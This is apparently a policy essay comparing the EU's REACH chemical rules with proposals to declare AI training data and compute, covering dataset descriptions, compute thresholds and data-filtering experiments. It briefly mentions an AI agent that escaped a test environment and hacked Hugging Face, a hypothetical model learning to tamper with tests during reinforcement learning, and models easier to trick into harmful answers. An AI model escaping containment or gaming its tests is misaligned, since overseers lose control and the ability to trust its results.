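REACH exempts polymers from registration. ECHA's *Guidance for monomers and polymers* (2023) explains that there are potentially very many of them and that regulators generally consider them of low concern because their molecules are so big. Companies may instead have to register the monomers, which are generally of higher concern.

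This duty extends to monomers that have already reacted, because the European Court of Justice ruled in case C-558/07 that "monomer" covers both reacted and unreacted molecules (European Rubber Journal, *EchA says unreacted monomers in polymers may need registration*, 2012). An importer of finished plastic may therefore have to register a substance that no longer exists in the plastic as a separate molecule. This is the closest REACH comes to a duty to declare training data, since a trained model doesn't contain its training documents as files either, though it can sometimes reproduce passages from them.

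The practical reason for the polymer rule also applies to AI, because many models draw on the same few public archives, and describing an archive once is less work than describing it again for every model. The safety reason does not apply. A plastic is usually less hazardous than its monomers, so little is lost by exempting it, whereas a model can do things that no document in its training data could do. A regulator that copied the whole rule would collect descriptions of datasets and exempt the model, which most needs testing. The exemption has come into question even for plastics. According to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates chemical testing rules, a European Commission proposal from April 2022 would have required registration for some polymers. The polymer rule is a reasonable precedent for requiring developers to declare inputs only if the model is tested as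 well.

### A web crawl described like naphtha

Suppose a developer trains a model on English text from the Common Crawl archive. The developer removes formatting code, discards pages that are low-quality or not in English, and deletes duplicates and near-duplicates. The table compares ECHA's naphtha entry with an entry for this dataset. The dataset and its figures are invented.

| | Naphtha | Web-crawl dataset |
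|---|---|---|
| Name | Naphtha (petroleum), catalytic reformed | Web text, English, filtered and deduplicated |
| Source | Crude oil | Common Crawl, all snapshots from January to June 2025 |
| Process | Catalytic reforming, then distillation | Text extraction, language filter, quality filter, deduplication, in that order, with the version of each program |
| Cut-off points | 4 to 12 carbon atoms; boils at about 30 to 220 °C | Pages of 100 to 50,000 tokens; quality score above 0.8; no two pages with more than 70 per cent of their text in common |
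| Main contents | Toluene 20–25%, xylene 15–20% | News 15–20%, discussion forums 10–15%, reference and teaching material 10–15%, shops 5–10%, other groups below 5% each |
| Contents relevant to hazard | Benzene 1–10% | Laboratory methods in virology 0.001–0.003%; working attack code 0.01–0.02% |

The dataset entry is much more informative than "text from the internet", and the developer could write it without listing individual pages. It probably couldn't name constituents as the naphtha entry does, because no website is likely to supply a tenth of a broad crawl. ECHA already deals with this problem in enzyme concentrates, where most constituents other than the enzyme are present at below 1 per cent, so registrants may report them in groups such as proteins, carbohydrates and salts.

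In one respect a dataset is easier to identify than naphtha. Refineries need concentration ranges because crude oil varies from field to field and so does each batch they produce. A training dataset is a set of files whose contents stay the same once the developer stops editing them. The developer can count the pages in each group and compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It needs ranges only if it wants one entry to cover several versions. It will often know the proportions because it chose them. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur note in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (2024) that Meta, for example, used set proportions of different kinds of content to train Llama 2.

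The cut-off points are harder to interpret. Unlike a boiling point of 220 °C, which means the same in every laboratory, a quality score of 0.8 is meaningless without the program that assigned it, and that program is often a trained model itself. Hausenloy and colleagues report that Meta filtered the data for Llama 3 with classifiers of this kind. An honest entry would have to identify the classifier and describe what its makers trained it to select, not just list "quality filtering".

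Sorting data into groups is a more serious difficulty. Chemists agree on what benzene is, but a forum thread in which a doctor explains vaccines could count as discussion, health information or teaching material. Two developers with identical files could therefore honestly report different percentages for the same group.

Chemistry has a common vocabulary because organizations maintain it. An international union maintains the rules for systematic names, and another assigns four-part codes to enzymes. For refinery products, ECHA still refers companies to a list of terms that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in 1978. Somebody could write a similar list for training data, ideally with sample pages that developers could sort to check that they apply the terms in the same way. The list wouldn't have to be perfect, since ECHA's own identifiers aren't. Its system automatically assigns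 a number to any substance that arrives without one, and the agency admits that nobody has checked the vast majority of these entries. The same substance can get two numbers if two companies give it different names.

The rule in the last row of the table is the part of REACH most worth copying. The EU's public summary template uses size alone to determine which public datasets must be named, so a small collection of dangerous material can go unnamed. Under the chemical rule, a developer would have to name such material in any amount. That would require an agreed list of hazardous subjects, and it would be worth the trouble only if such small amounts affect what a model can do, which is a separate question.

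A size threshold also gives developers a reason to divide a large dataset into small ones. ECHA closes a similar loophole. Suppose a company makes 1,200 tonnes a year of a substance that is half C and half D, and gets permission to register C and D separately. Each registration then covers 600 tonnes, but the company still has to supply the hazard data required above 1,000 tonnes. A registry for datasets could likewise base the duty on the size of the whole collection.

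### When two datasets are the same

Before registering a substance, a company must ask ECHA whether anyone has already registered it, so that the companies can share hazard data. A registry of datasets could also save work, since one description of a Common Crawl snapshot would serve every developer who used it, and each would need to describe only its own filtering. The registry would first need a test for whether two datasets are the same.

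ECHA's tests for whether two substances are the same apply fairly well to datasets. Copper sulphate has one registration whether or not its crystals contain water, and a mineral remains the same mineral after grinding or sieving. Compressing a dataset or splitting its text into tokens seems to be a similar change, because the content stays the same. A purified extract, by contrast, is a different substance from the original extract. Filtering and deduplication change the proportions of a crawl much as purification changes those of an extract, so the resulting dataset would need its own entry. A substance with a narrow range of constituents is also different from one with a broad range, so by the same logic a selection of only the longest pages would not count as the full dataset.

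The REACH rule on sources causes problems when applied to datasets. REACH treats a fat derivative made from sunflower oil as a different substance from the one made from soya oil. If web crawls from January and February likewise counted as different sources, a developer that refreshed its data every month would have to file paperwork for twelve new datasets a year. Web pages do change in a month, but a regulator would learn nothing from most of those filings.

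The rule for enzymes would be a more sensible model. Two enzyme concentrates that do the same job, and so have the same code, can count as one substance even if different organisms produced them, provided their hazardous properties do not differ significantly. Similarly, a later web crawl would stay under the existing entry if the developer processed it in the same way, its composition remained within the declared ranges, and it brought in no new hazardous material. A developer that changed its quality filter would have to file again.

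### Harder cases

A licensed archive is easier to name than a web crawl. If a newspaper licenses its back catalogue to a developer, a list of titles and dates is enough to identify it. Either party could name the material, since the publisher has the catalogue and the developer has the contract, and any reluctance to do so will be commercial. The developer may know much less about material that a vendor commissioned, such as example answers written by thousands of freelancers. Only the vendor knows who the writers were, what instructions they had and whether it checked that they weren't pasting in answers from a chatbot.

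Conversations between users and a company's own chatbot are harder to name. Only the developer can describe them, and it can't publish a list of the contents without exposing its users. It could give the product, the dates, the countries and languages, the rule for including or excluding users, and the steps for removing personal details. It could also give each topic's share as a range. REACH requires roughly the same kind of description for a plant extract. But the chatbot wrote about half of each conversation, so the data is partly synthetic, and the developer would also have to say which model wrote the replies.

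Fermentation is a good chemical comparison for fully synthetic data. A company that grows a product in microbes identifies the organism, down to the strain if necessary, along with the culture medium, the conditions and the purification steps. A developer that trains on text from another company's model can give similar information. The model corresponds to the organism, its exact version to the strain, the prompts to the medium, and any filtering of the answers to purification. The developer knows all of these except, perhaps, the exact version, since a company can update a model without changing its name.

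The developer can't describe what the other model learned from. ECHA does not require a registrant to trace its yeast's ancestry, but a model can pass on parts of its training that may concern a regulator. If the other model has its own declaration, the developer could refer to it for the missing information. If that model comes from a company outside the system, the regulator can't trace the data any further. Hausenloy and colleagues consider such unregulated models the main danger of synthetic data, because they could produce material that teaches dangerous skills to other models. They also point out that a developer can generate data in secret on its own machines, perhaps with an unreleased model that has no safeguards yet. No supplier would know about data made this way.

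Some synthetic text gets into training data by accident, because any recent web crawl contains pages written by chatbots. In REACH terms this text is an impurity, and under the usual rule the developer would have to report it once it reached 1 per cent. The developer could only estimate the share, because no program reliably separates machine-written text from human writing.

Reinforcement-learning environments raise the most basic difficulty, because the training material doesn't exist when training starts. An environment is a set of tasks in a simulated setting, with a rule for scoring attempts. It might consist of a thousand faulty computer programs, some editing tools, and tests that show whether each program now works. The model makes many attempts at each task and learns from those that score well, so its training material is text it has just written.

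Chemicals law offers a precedent for leaving out the text a model generates in its attempts during training. REACH altogether excludes "non-isolated intermediates", which are substances that form inside the equipment during manufacture, turn into something else and never leave except as samples. A model's attempts are similar, since the training process produces them, uses them and often has no further need of them. But the exclusion is tolerable for chemicals because the company has to register and test the final product. If a regulator receives only a declaration of inputs, the same exclusion would hide a whole stage of training.

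ECHA's rule for complex reaction products is more useful. When nobody can state the product's composition, the registrant names the starting materials and the type of reaction. For an environment, the starting materials are the model before this stage and the set of tasks. The reaction is the scoring rule, the available tools and the number of attempts. If the developer bought the environment, the vendor can describe the tasks and the scoring, but only the developer knows which model it used and for how long.

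ECHA warns that the type of reaction gives only generic information about what the reaction produces, so in many cases the registrant must also supply a chromatogram. The equivalent for AI would be a description of the attempts made during training, based on a sample of the logs. A developer can't make a full declaration before training, because the attempts don't exist yet, but it can make one before selling the model if it has kept them.

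### Reports from those who sell data

Hausenloy and colleagues want developers and data vendors above a certain threshold to disclose their pretraining and post-training datasets to a government auditor through a secure platform. They include vendors because vendors sometimes know more about the data than their customers do. The reports would cover the datasets' size, sources, composition, filtering and any significant changes. It isn't clear whether the auditor would receive the data or only a description, because they write of disclosing datasets but list items that belong in a description. Vendors would also have to verify the identity of customers who buy large amounts or sensitive kinds of data, much as banks do with people who open accounts.

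One reason to involve vendors is that they know where their data came from. A company that commissioned 50,000 chemistry questions could describe them once for every developer that bought them. Vendors' records would also show who buys which datasets. If a little-known firm bought several large collections of data on pathogens, a regulator could notice before the firm had trained a model.

Vendors supply only some of the training data, however. Developers also crawl the web, collect their own users' conversations and generate synthetic data themselves. Data that vendors do sell is easy to copy, and Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that tracing every copy after a leak or resale may be nearly impossible. For crawled data, they discuss a separate rule requiring organisations that collect web pages to report their sources in a standard form.

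Under the monomer rule, a plastics manufacturer does not have to register a monomer that a supplier has already registered. AI developers and data vendors could divide the work the same way, with the developer referring to a vendor's entry where there is one and describing everything else itself. No dataset would go undeclared just because its vendor was too small or too far away for the regulator to reach. Developers would also have a reason to prefer vendors that had filed, since buying from others would mean more paperwork.

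### What remains of the objection

Variable composition is a poor reason for refusing to declare training data. Refineries sell liquids that vary more than any finished dataset, and REACH still requires refineries to specify the source, process and cut-off points. The lack of a common vocabulary is a real obstacle, but standards bodies have overcome it before. Until they do so for training data, developers can publish their own definitions alongside their percentages.

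The objection is stronger where a model produces the training material. Two developers could buy the same environment, describe it identically in their declarations and train different models in it. One model might learn to repair faulty programs, while the other learned to tamper with the tests. Both declarations would be accurate, but a regulator could not use them to tell the models apart. The developer therefore has to describe what the model did as well as what it was given, which makes the declaration partly a report on the model's behaviour. The more developers rely on reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the less anyone can learn from a list of sources about how they made a model.

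## Measuring the inputs: tonnes, tokens and compute

An input declaration needs quantities as well as names, because even a precise description of the training data doesn't show how much training a developer did with it. Under REACH, the tonnage of a substance that a company makes or imports each year determines how much it has to find out about that substance. AI law has begun to use training compute in a similar way, but compute measures something different from tonnage.

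### What each tonnage band adds

REACH has four tonnage bands, which start at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year for each manufacturer or importer. Each higher band adds to the requirements of the bands below it.

| Tonnes a year | What the dossier adds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Physical properties and basic hazard data | Flammability, skin irritation, short-term toxicity to water fleas |
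| 10 or more | Further hazard data and a chemical safety report | A 28-day toxicity study, a first check for effects on reproduction |
| 100 or more | Proposals for longer studies | A 90-day toxicity study, effects on unborn young, long-term effects on fish |
| 1,000 or more | Proposals for the most demanding studies | Further reproductive studies and, in some cases, a cancer study |

From 100 tonnes, companies submit proposals for the longer studies before running them, so ECHA can prevent unnecessary animal tests. A company whose output reaches the next band must immediately tell ECHA what further information it needs. For the chemical safety report, the company assesses the substance's dangers to health and the environment. If the substance is hazardous, the company must also estimate exposure in each identified use.

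When a factory makes more of a chemical, its hazard (the harm it can do) stays the same, but exposure (how much of it people and the environment meet) tends to rise. Risk is the harm to expect from the two together. The European Union explains in the recitals to REACH that it tied the information requirements to volume because volumes "provide an indication of the potential for exposure". It adds, as a practical reason, that a company should have to assess a substance only above a volume at which it can afford to. The EU's earlier rules for new substances required tests from 10 kilograms a year.

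A company's tonnage band determines what it must file, but the Chemical Industries Association tells its members that the models used to estimate exposure need a precise figure. A company with 20,000 tonnes to register might enter 25,000 to leave a margin. But if the lead registrant based the shared safety report on 100,000 tonnes, the report's exposure estimates could be wrong for the smaller company.

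Tonnage is only a rough guide to exposure. A thousand tonnes of a solvent that never leaves sealed equipment may reach fewer people than ten tonnes in a household spray. REACH partly allows for this by requiring less information on intermediates that companies keep under strict containment. It also takes some account of hazard in the lowest tonnage band, where existing substances with no sign of serious hazard need only data on physical properties.

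### How developers estimate training compute

Developers rarely count arithmetic operations one by one. For a language model, they can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of data:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed in training. To predict the next token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for every token.

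Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Both inputs to the formula need careful definition. In a "mixture of experts" model, only some of the parameters are used for each token, and N should count only those active parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, using the total would make the compute estimate twenty times too high. McKernon and colleagues want developers to register both the total and the active count.

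D is also ambiguous, because the size of a dataset is not the amount of data processed in training. The collection behind GPT-3 contained 499 billion tokens, but OpenAI trained the model on only 300 billion, going through the Wikipedia portion more than three times and using less than half of the main web crawl. With 175 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the tokens processed and 5.2 × 10²³ for the whole collection. A developer required to declare "the amount of training data" could honestly report either 300 billion or 499 billion tokens.

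The other method uses hardware records. The developer multiplies the hours its chips ran by their maximum speed and by utilisation, the fraction of that speed they achieved. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, with utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. The H100's maximum speed is 989 trillion operations a second in the number format Meta used. These figures give between 4.2 and 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 10 to 25 per cent more than the formula gives. Some of the difference probably comes from time the chips lost to restarts or spent on work outside the main run. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models allow providers to use either method.

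Hardware records are the better choice for reinforcement learning, because the developer may train on only some of the model's attempts. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, whether or not the developer later trains on it. A developer who applied the 6ND formula only to the attempts it kept would leave out the compute used to generate the others.

Operations are also a less uniform unit than tonnes, because chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with 8-bit ones, which are less precise but faster. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute behind commercial models, writes in a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) that 8-bit arithmetic usually runs about twice as fast as 16-bit, but 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A legal limit in FLOP does not distinguish between the two formats, so a useful declaration would also state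 the number format.

### The thresholds and what counts towards them

Three thresholds matter most in current law. The last column shows the rough cost of that much computing on rented H100 chips, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip per hour.

| Training compute | Where it applies | What it triggers | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | European Commission guidelines | The Commission generally treats a model that produces language, or makes images or video from text, as general-purpose | $140,000 |
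| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | The Act presumes that the model has systemic risk | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The model counts as a "frontier" model, with safety duties for its developer | $140 million |

Llama 3.1 405B is above both European thresholds and below the American one. GPT-3, from 2020, is above only the lowest.

Legislators expected these numbers to become outdated. The AI Act allows the Commission to amend the 10²⁵ threshold in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware. Every year from 2027, California's technology department must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model.

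The thresholds would be easier to compare if everyone counted the same operations. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes all computation "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before release, and mentions pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning clearly belongs on that list too. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data. (How the rules treat a company that modifies somebody else's model is a separate matter.)

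Synthetic data can add a lot to a model's compute total. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens, then trains a model with 50 billion parameters on those tokens and 5 trillion others. Generating the text takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the new model takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total under the European rules includes both, so it is 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. The training run alone would have been less than half the threshold.

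If the developer bought that synthetic text from another company, it might not know how much compute was used to produce the text. The vendor would have to supply that figure, along with the description of the data.

Abandoned runs are harder to classify. A developer may train for a month, find a fault and start over. It intended the first attempt to produce a more capable model, so the recital's wording could cover it. But nothing from that month survives in the model on sale, so counting it would make the model look more capable than it is. Small experiments that help a developer choose its settings raise the same question, because they contribute knowledge but no parameters. A declaration could list both on separate lines, so that a regulator could see all the compute used without adding these runs to the figure that triggers the duties.

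### Ten per cent for compute, five per cent for tokens

McKernon and colleagues propose that reported compute should be within 10 per cent of an independent assessment. They would allow an error of 5 per cent in the number of tokens and 10 per cent in the number of parameters.

These are strict tolerances for quantities that nobody has defined precisely. The two compute estimates for Llama 3.1 405B differ by at least the compute tolerance, even though both use Meta's numbers. The tolerances are also not very consistent with each other. If a developer overstates its parameters by 10 per cent and its tokens by 5 per cent, a regulator who multiplies them will get a compute figure that is 15.5 per cent too high.

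Token counts also depend on the software that splits text into tokens. Meta found that the version it introduced with Llama 3 produced up to 15 per cent fewer tokens than the Llama 2 version. Two developers could therefore hold identical text and report numbers that differ by three times the tolerance. To avoid this, the form could specify that developers report the size of the text in bytes, or that they all count tokens with the same program.

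A registry could measure compute to within 10 per cent if it specified the method and the supporting records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing in chip-hours, with the type of chip, the model and the purpose of each job. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. Their system measures a whole company's computing rather than a single model's.

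In most cases, a regulator doesn't need that much precision. The legal thresholds are ten or a hundred times apart, so an error of 20 per cent wouldn't move a model at 4 × 10²⁵ across one. The error matters for a model near a threshold, because its developer has a reason to choose whichever method gives the lower number. Chemical companies have a similar reason to prefer a lower tonnage band. According to ECHA's *Tonnage band changes may now be taken into account* (2022), a company that moves to a lower band after receiving a draft decision on its dossier has to prove its volume. An AI regulator could likewise require detailed records only from developers who report a figure just below a threshold.

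### Exposure and capability

Tonnage and training compute both determine how much paperwork the maker of a regulated product has to do. But tonnage is a proxy for exposure, while training compute is a proxy for capability, which is much closer to hazard. More compute generally makes a model better at writing software or answering biology questions, and some of those skills are dangerous if misused. Training compute doesn't measure exposure, because it stays the same whether ten people use the model or a billion.

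The closest match to tonnage is how widely a model is used, which already has a minor role in the AI Act. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as having systemic risk, and one of the criteria is the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market when a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The Commission can also consider the number of registered end-users.

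A developer could measure use in other ways, such as tokens produced each year or chip-hours spent serving customers. Dean and Larsen's proposed logs would separate computing for customers from research, internal use and monitoring. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also recommends that companies publish how they allocate compute, among other figures. Both proposals are meant to track how fast AI is developing, but the same records would give a regulator something close to a yearly tonnage.

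Such a figure would cover much of the industry's activity that training compute leaves out. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. At the prices in the table of thresholds, that would pay for about 70 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. The final training run of any one model is only a small share of such a company's spending. The rest goes on things like experiments, other models and serving customers.

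The number of tokens a model produces is a poor guide to how many people its use affects, because a programming agent that runs all day may produce more tokens than a thousand people asking for recipes. A developer that publishes a model's parameters also can't count the copies other people make and run, whereas a chemical manufacturer at least knows how many tonnes it made.

The worst harms from AI may not require wide use. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had escaped from a test environment. A regulator that based developers' duties on their number of customers would have had no reason to look at an agent still in testing. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a single user may be enough. But for harms that add up across many people, such as bad medical advice or biased screening of job applicants, how widely a model is used matters about as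 much as tonnage does for a solvent.

A REACH-style system for AI would need to measure both compute and usage. Compute could determine which models need tests for dangerous capabilities, and usage could determine how thoroughly a developer must study everyday harms. A small model on half a billion phones might have light duties under a compute threshold but heavy ones under a usage threshold, while the reverse would be true of a powerful model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

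### The same result for less compute

A tonne of benzene is as hazardous now as it was in 2007, but the capability a developer can get from 10²⁵ FLOP keeps rising as training methods and data improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. After about 15 months, developers could reproduce a model trained at the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with only the European threshold of 10²⁵.

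The argument about tolerances therefore seems minor, because at sixfold a year, a 10 per cent error in the compute figure equals less than three weeks of progress.

The rate is uncertain. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed for a given standard was halving every eight or nine months, which is less than threefold a year. At that speed, the move from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would take more than two years. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests an even lower rate. Patel and Han trained small models using different combinations of the publicly known training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared the results on fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years,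 or a little under twofold a year.

Differences in scale and scope can partly explain why these results disagree. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, about a millionth of the compute at the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and studied only pretraining with published methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's made-up example, a mixture-of-experts design saves 10 per cent at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A small experiment can therefore miss much of the progress at the largest companies, which also have private methods and data. No single rate of improvement applies to every developer, so a threshold that fell by a fixed percentage every year would be wrong for many of them.

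Patel and Han's result is also relevant to what a declaration should contain. If most of the gain in pretraining comes from better data, two models trained with the same compute can differ a great deal because one developer chose its text more carefully. A compute figure is hard to interpret without a description of the data. Their experiment is too small to establish this for the most advanced models, but it gives a better reason to declare data and compute together than anything in REACH does.

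In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that outside estimates had usually been too high. Some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP were among the most capable in the world when they came out. Nesov had guessed that one group of them, the Opus 4 models, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for their initial training, and has now lowered that estimate considerably.

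Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own can miss powerful models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish believes the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

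Under a compute threshold, the less efficient of two developers with equally capable models is more likely to have to file. A company can even avoid filing by training more efficiently, though its model is just as dangerous as before. Tonnage thresholds don't have this flaw, because a chemical company that finds a cheaper process still makes the same number of tonnes.

### Compute as a first filter

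On LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. If developers can build dangerous models with modest amounts of compute, monitors who watch only the largest computing clusters will miss them. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. Nesov roughly estimated that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 may have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods discovered since then may have cut that to a third, so a developer using them would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. The most capable models still take a great deal of compute when they first appear, but the amount needed to copy them falls quickly.

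A threshold has less to do in a registry than in an international agreement, because it only has to determine which developers fill in a form. Compute suits this purpose because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but can't test the model until it exists. The AI Act uses this by requiring providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that they will meet it. Compute is also expensive, so the threshold exempts companies that could not afford much paperwork. REACH has a volume floor partly for the same reason.

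A compute threshold doesn't have to be the only test. Under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations can argue that the model presents no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. McKernon and colleagues treat compute as a temporary proxy, to be replaced or supplemented once capability tests improve. They would also add other criteria for registration, such as 10¹⁴ tokens of training data or a trillion active parameters. For models trained mainly on data about dangerous subjects such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, they would lower the compute threshold to 10²³. REACH also distinguishes by likely hazard in its lowest tonnage band.

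The right threshold depends on the consequences of setting it too low or too high. If it is too low, developers must declare some harmless models, and if it is too high, the regulator may not learn that a dangerous model exists until something goes wrong. A short declaration takes little work even when it proves unnecessary, which favours a threshold of 10²⁵ or less over 10²⁶. Months of unnecessary tests are a greater burden, so a regulator might reasonably set a higher threshold for testing than for declaration. REACH's bands work in the same way, requiring inexpensive information at one tonne and expensive studies at a thousand.

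Some AI companies would prefer a measure closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn much of what they can do in science and programming. Loss is also a test result rather than an input, so a regulator that relied on it would be measuring the model, as REACH does with chemicals, and could do so only once a model existed.

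Declared compute figures are useful even when compute works badly as a threshold. A regulator that has the compute, a description of the data and the test results for fifty models can work out how much compute a given capability takes and how fast that amount is falling, then use that evidence to move the threshold. Outside estimates are a poor substitute. Nesov now thinks the Opus models probably used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make the earlier guess at least three times too high.

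## Whether knowing the inputs reveals the hazard

Training compute gives a regulator a rough idea of how capable a model is. It doesn't show whether the model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, or whether it will lie to its users. The third premise is that a description of the training data would help answer such questions. Experiments since 2025 support this premise fairly well for a model's knowledge, but much less well for its behaviour.

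### How REACH establishes hazard

REACH requires data on what a substance does, so a list of ingredients would not be enough. Stoykova (2025), in *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology*, explains that the standard data requirements still rest largely on animal tests, despite the rule that such tests be a last resort.

Annex XI of REACH lets companies predict some test results instead of running the tests. In read-across, a company uses the results for one substance to fill a gap in the data on a structurally similar one. If two solvents differ by a single carbon atom and the body breaks them down in the same way, a toxicity study of one may serve for both. The company has to justify the comparison, and ECHA can reject it. Companies can also use computer models that predict toxicity from structure, if the models are scientifically valid and cover the type of molecule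 being assessed.

Both methods start from the finished substance, because its raw materials can be a poor guide to its hazards. Sodium reacts violently with water and chlorine is a poisonous gas, but together they form table salt.

Ingredients are much more informative for mixtures, whose components don't normally react with each other. Under the EU's 2008 regulation on classification and labelling, a company that hasn't tested a mixture can calculate its acute toxicity:

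100 / ATE(mixture) = C₁ / ATE₁ + C₂ / ATE₂ + …

C is an ingredient's percentage of the mixture, and ATE is that ingredient's acute toxicity estimate, roughly the dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that kills half the test animals. A liquid that is 90 per cent water and 10 per cent an ingredient with an ATE of 100 has an ATE of 1,000, so a lethal dose of the liquid is ten times as large as a lethal dose of the ingredient.

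Judging an AI model by its training data means inferring a hazard from a list of ingredients and their percentages, as is done for chemical mixtures. This works for chemicals because someone has already tested the ingredients and their effects roughly add up. Nobody has a comparable hazard figure for a piece of training data such as a forum thread, so researchers have had to change the data and see what happens to the model.

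### Removing a subject from the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text and removed documents related to biological weapons from the data for the others. Their stricter filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. For the last 50 billion tokens, they also tried a milder filter, in which a second program checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This cut the deletions at that stage from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the training compute.

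O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are fairly harmless in themselves but stand in for more dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, against 25 per cent for guessing, so they removed the guessable questions. In one version they also scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

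O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a similar experiment in which they tried to remove medical knowledge. They deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole documents deleted, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered models scored around chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other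 subjects, and filtering had a greater effect on larger models. A regulator who knew only how much compute went into the largest filtered model would have greatly overestimated its medical knowledge.

A regulator can therefore learn something from a developer's account of what it removed from the training data, if the account covers the subject, the method and how often the filter misses relevant material. The regulator can infer more from a subject's removal than from its inclusion. If a developer thoroughly removed virology, the model is probably weak in virology, but if the material stayed in, the model could be strong, weak or almost entirely incapable in the subject.

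However, a category missing from a declaration is weaker evidence than a filter. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned some basic French from English documents because a few of them quoted French phrases. OpenAI could honestly have declared the data as "English web text".

Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and those leading models might work out some of the missing facts from related subjects. Filtering also can't stop a model from using what it reads later. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the summary of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. They point out that a person with the same search tool could also find the paper, so the model may not add much. That argument is less reassuring for an agent that can find and combine fifty papers on its own.

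Filtering has had less success with behaviour. In earlier studies, researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data, and some of the resulting models became easier to trick into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering affects facts and tendencies differently. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents keeps the model from learning the facts. But a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request.

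### Two hundred and fifty documents

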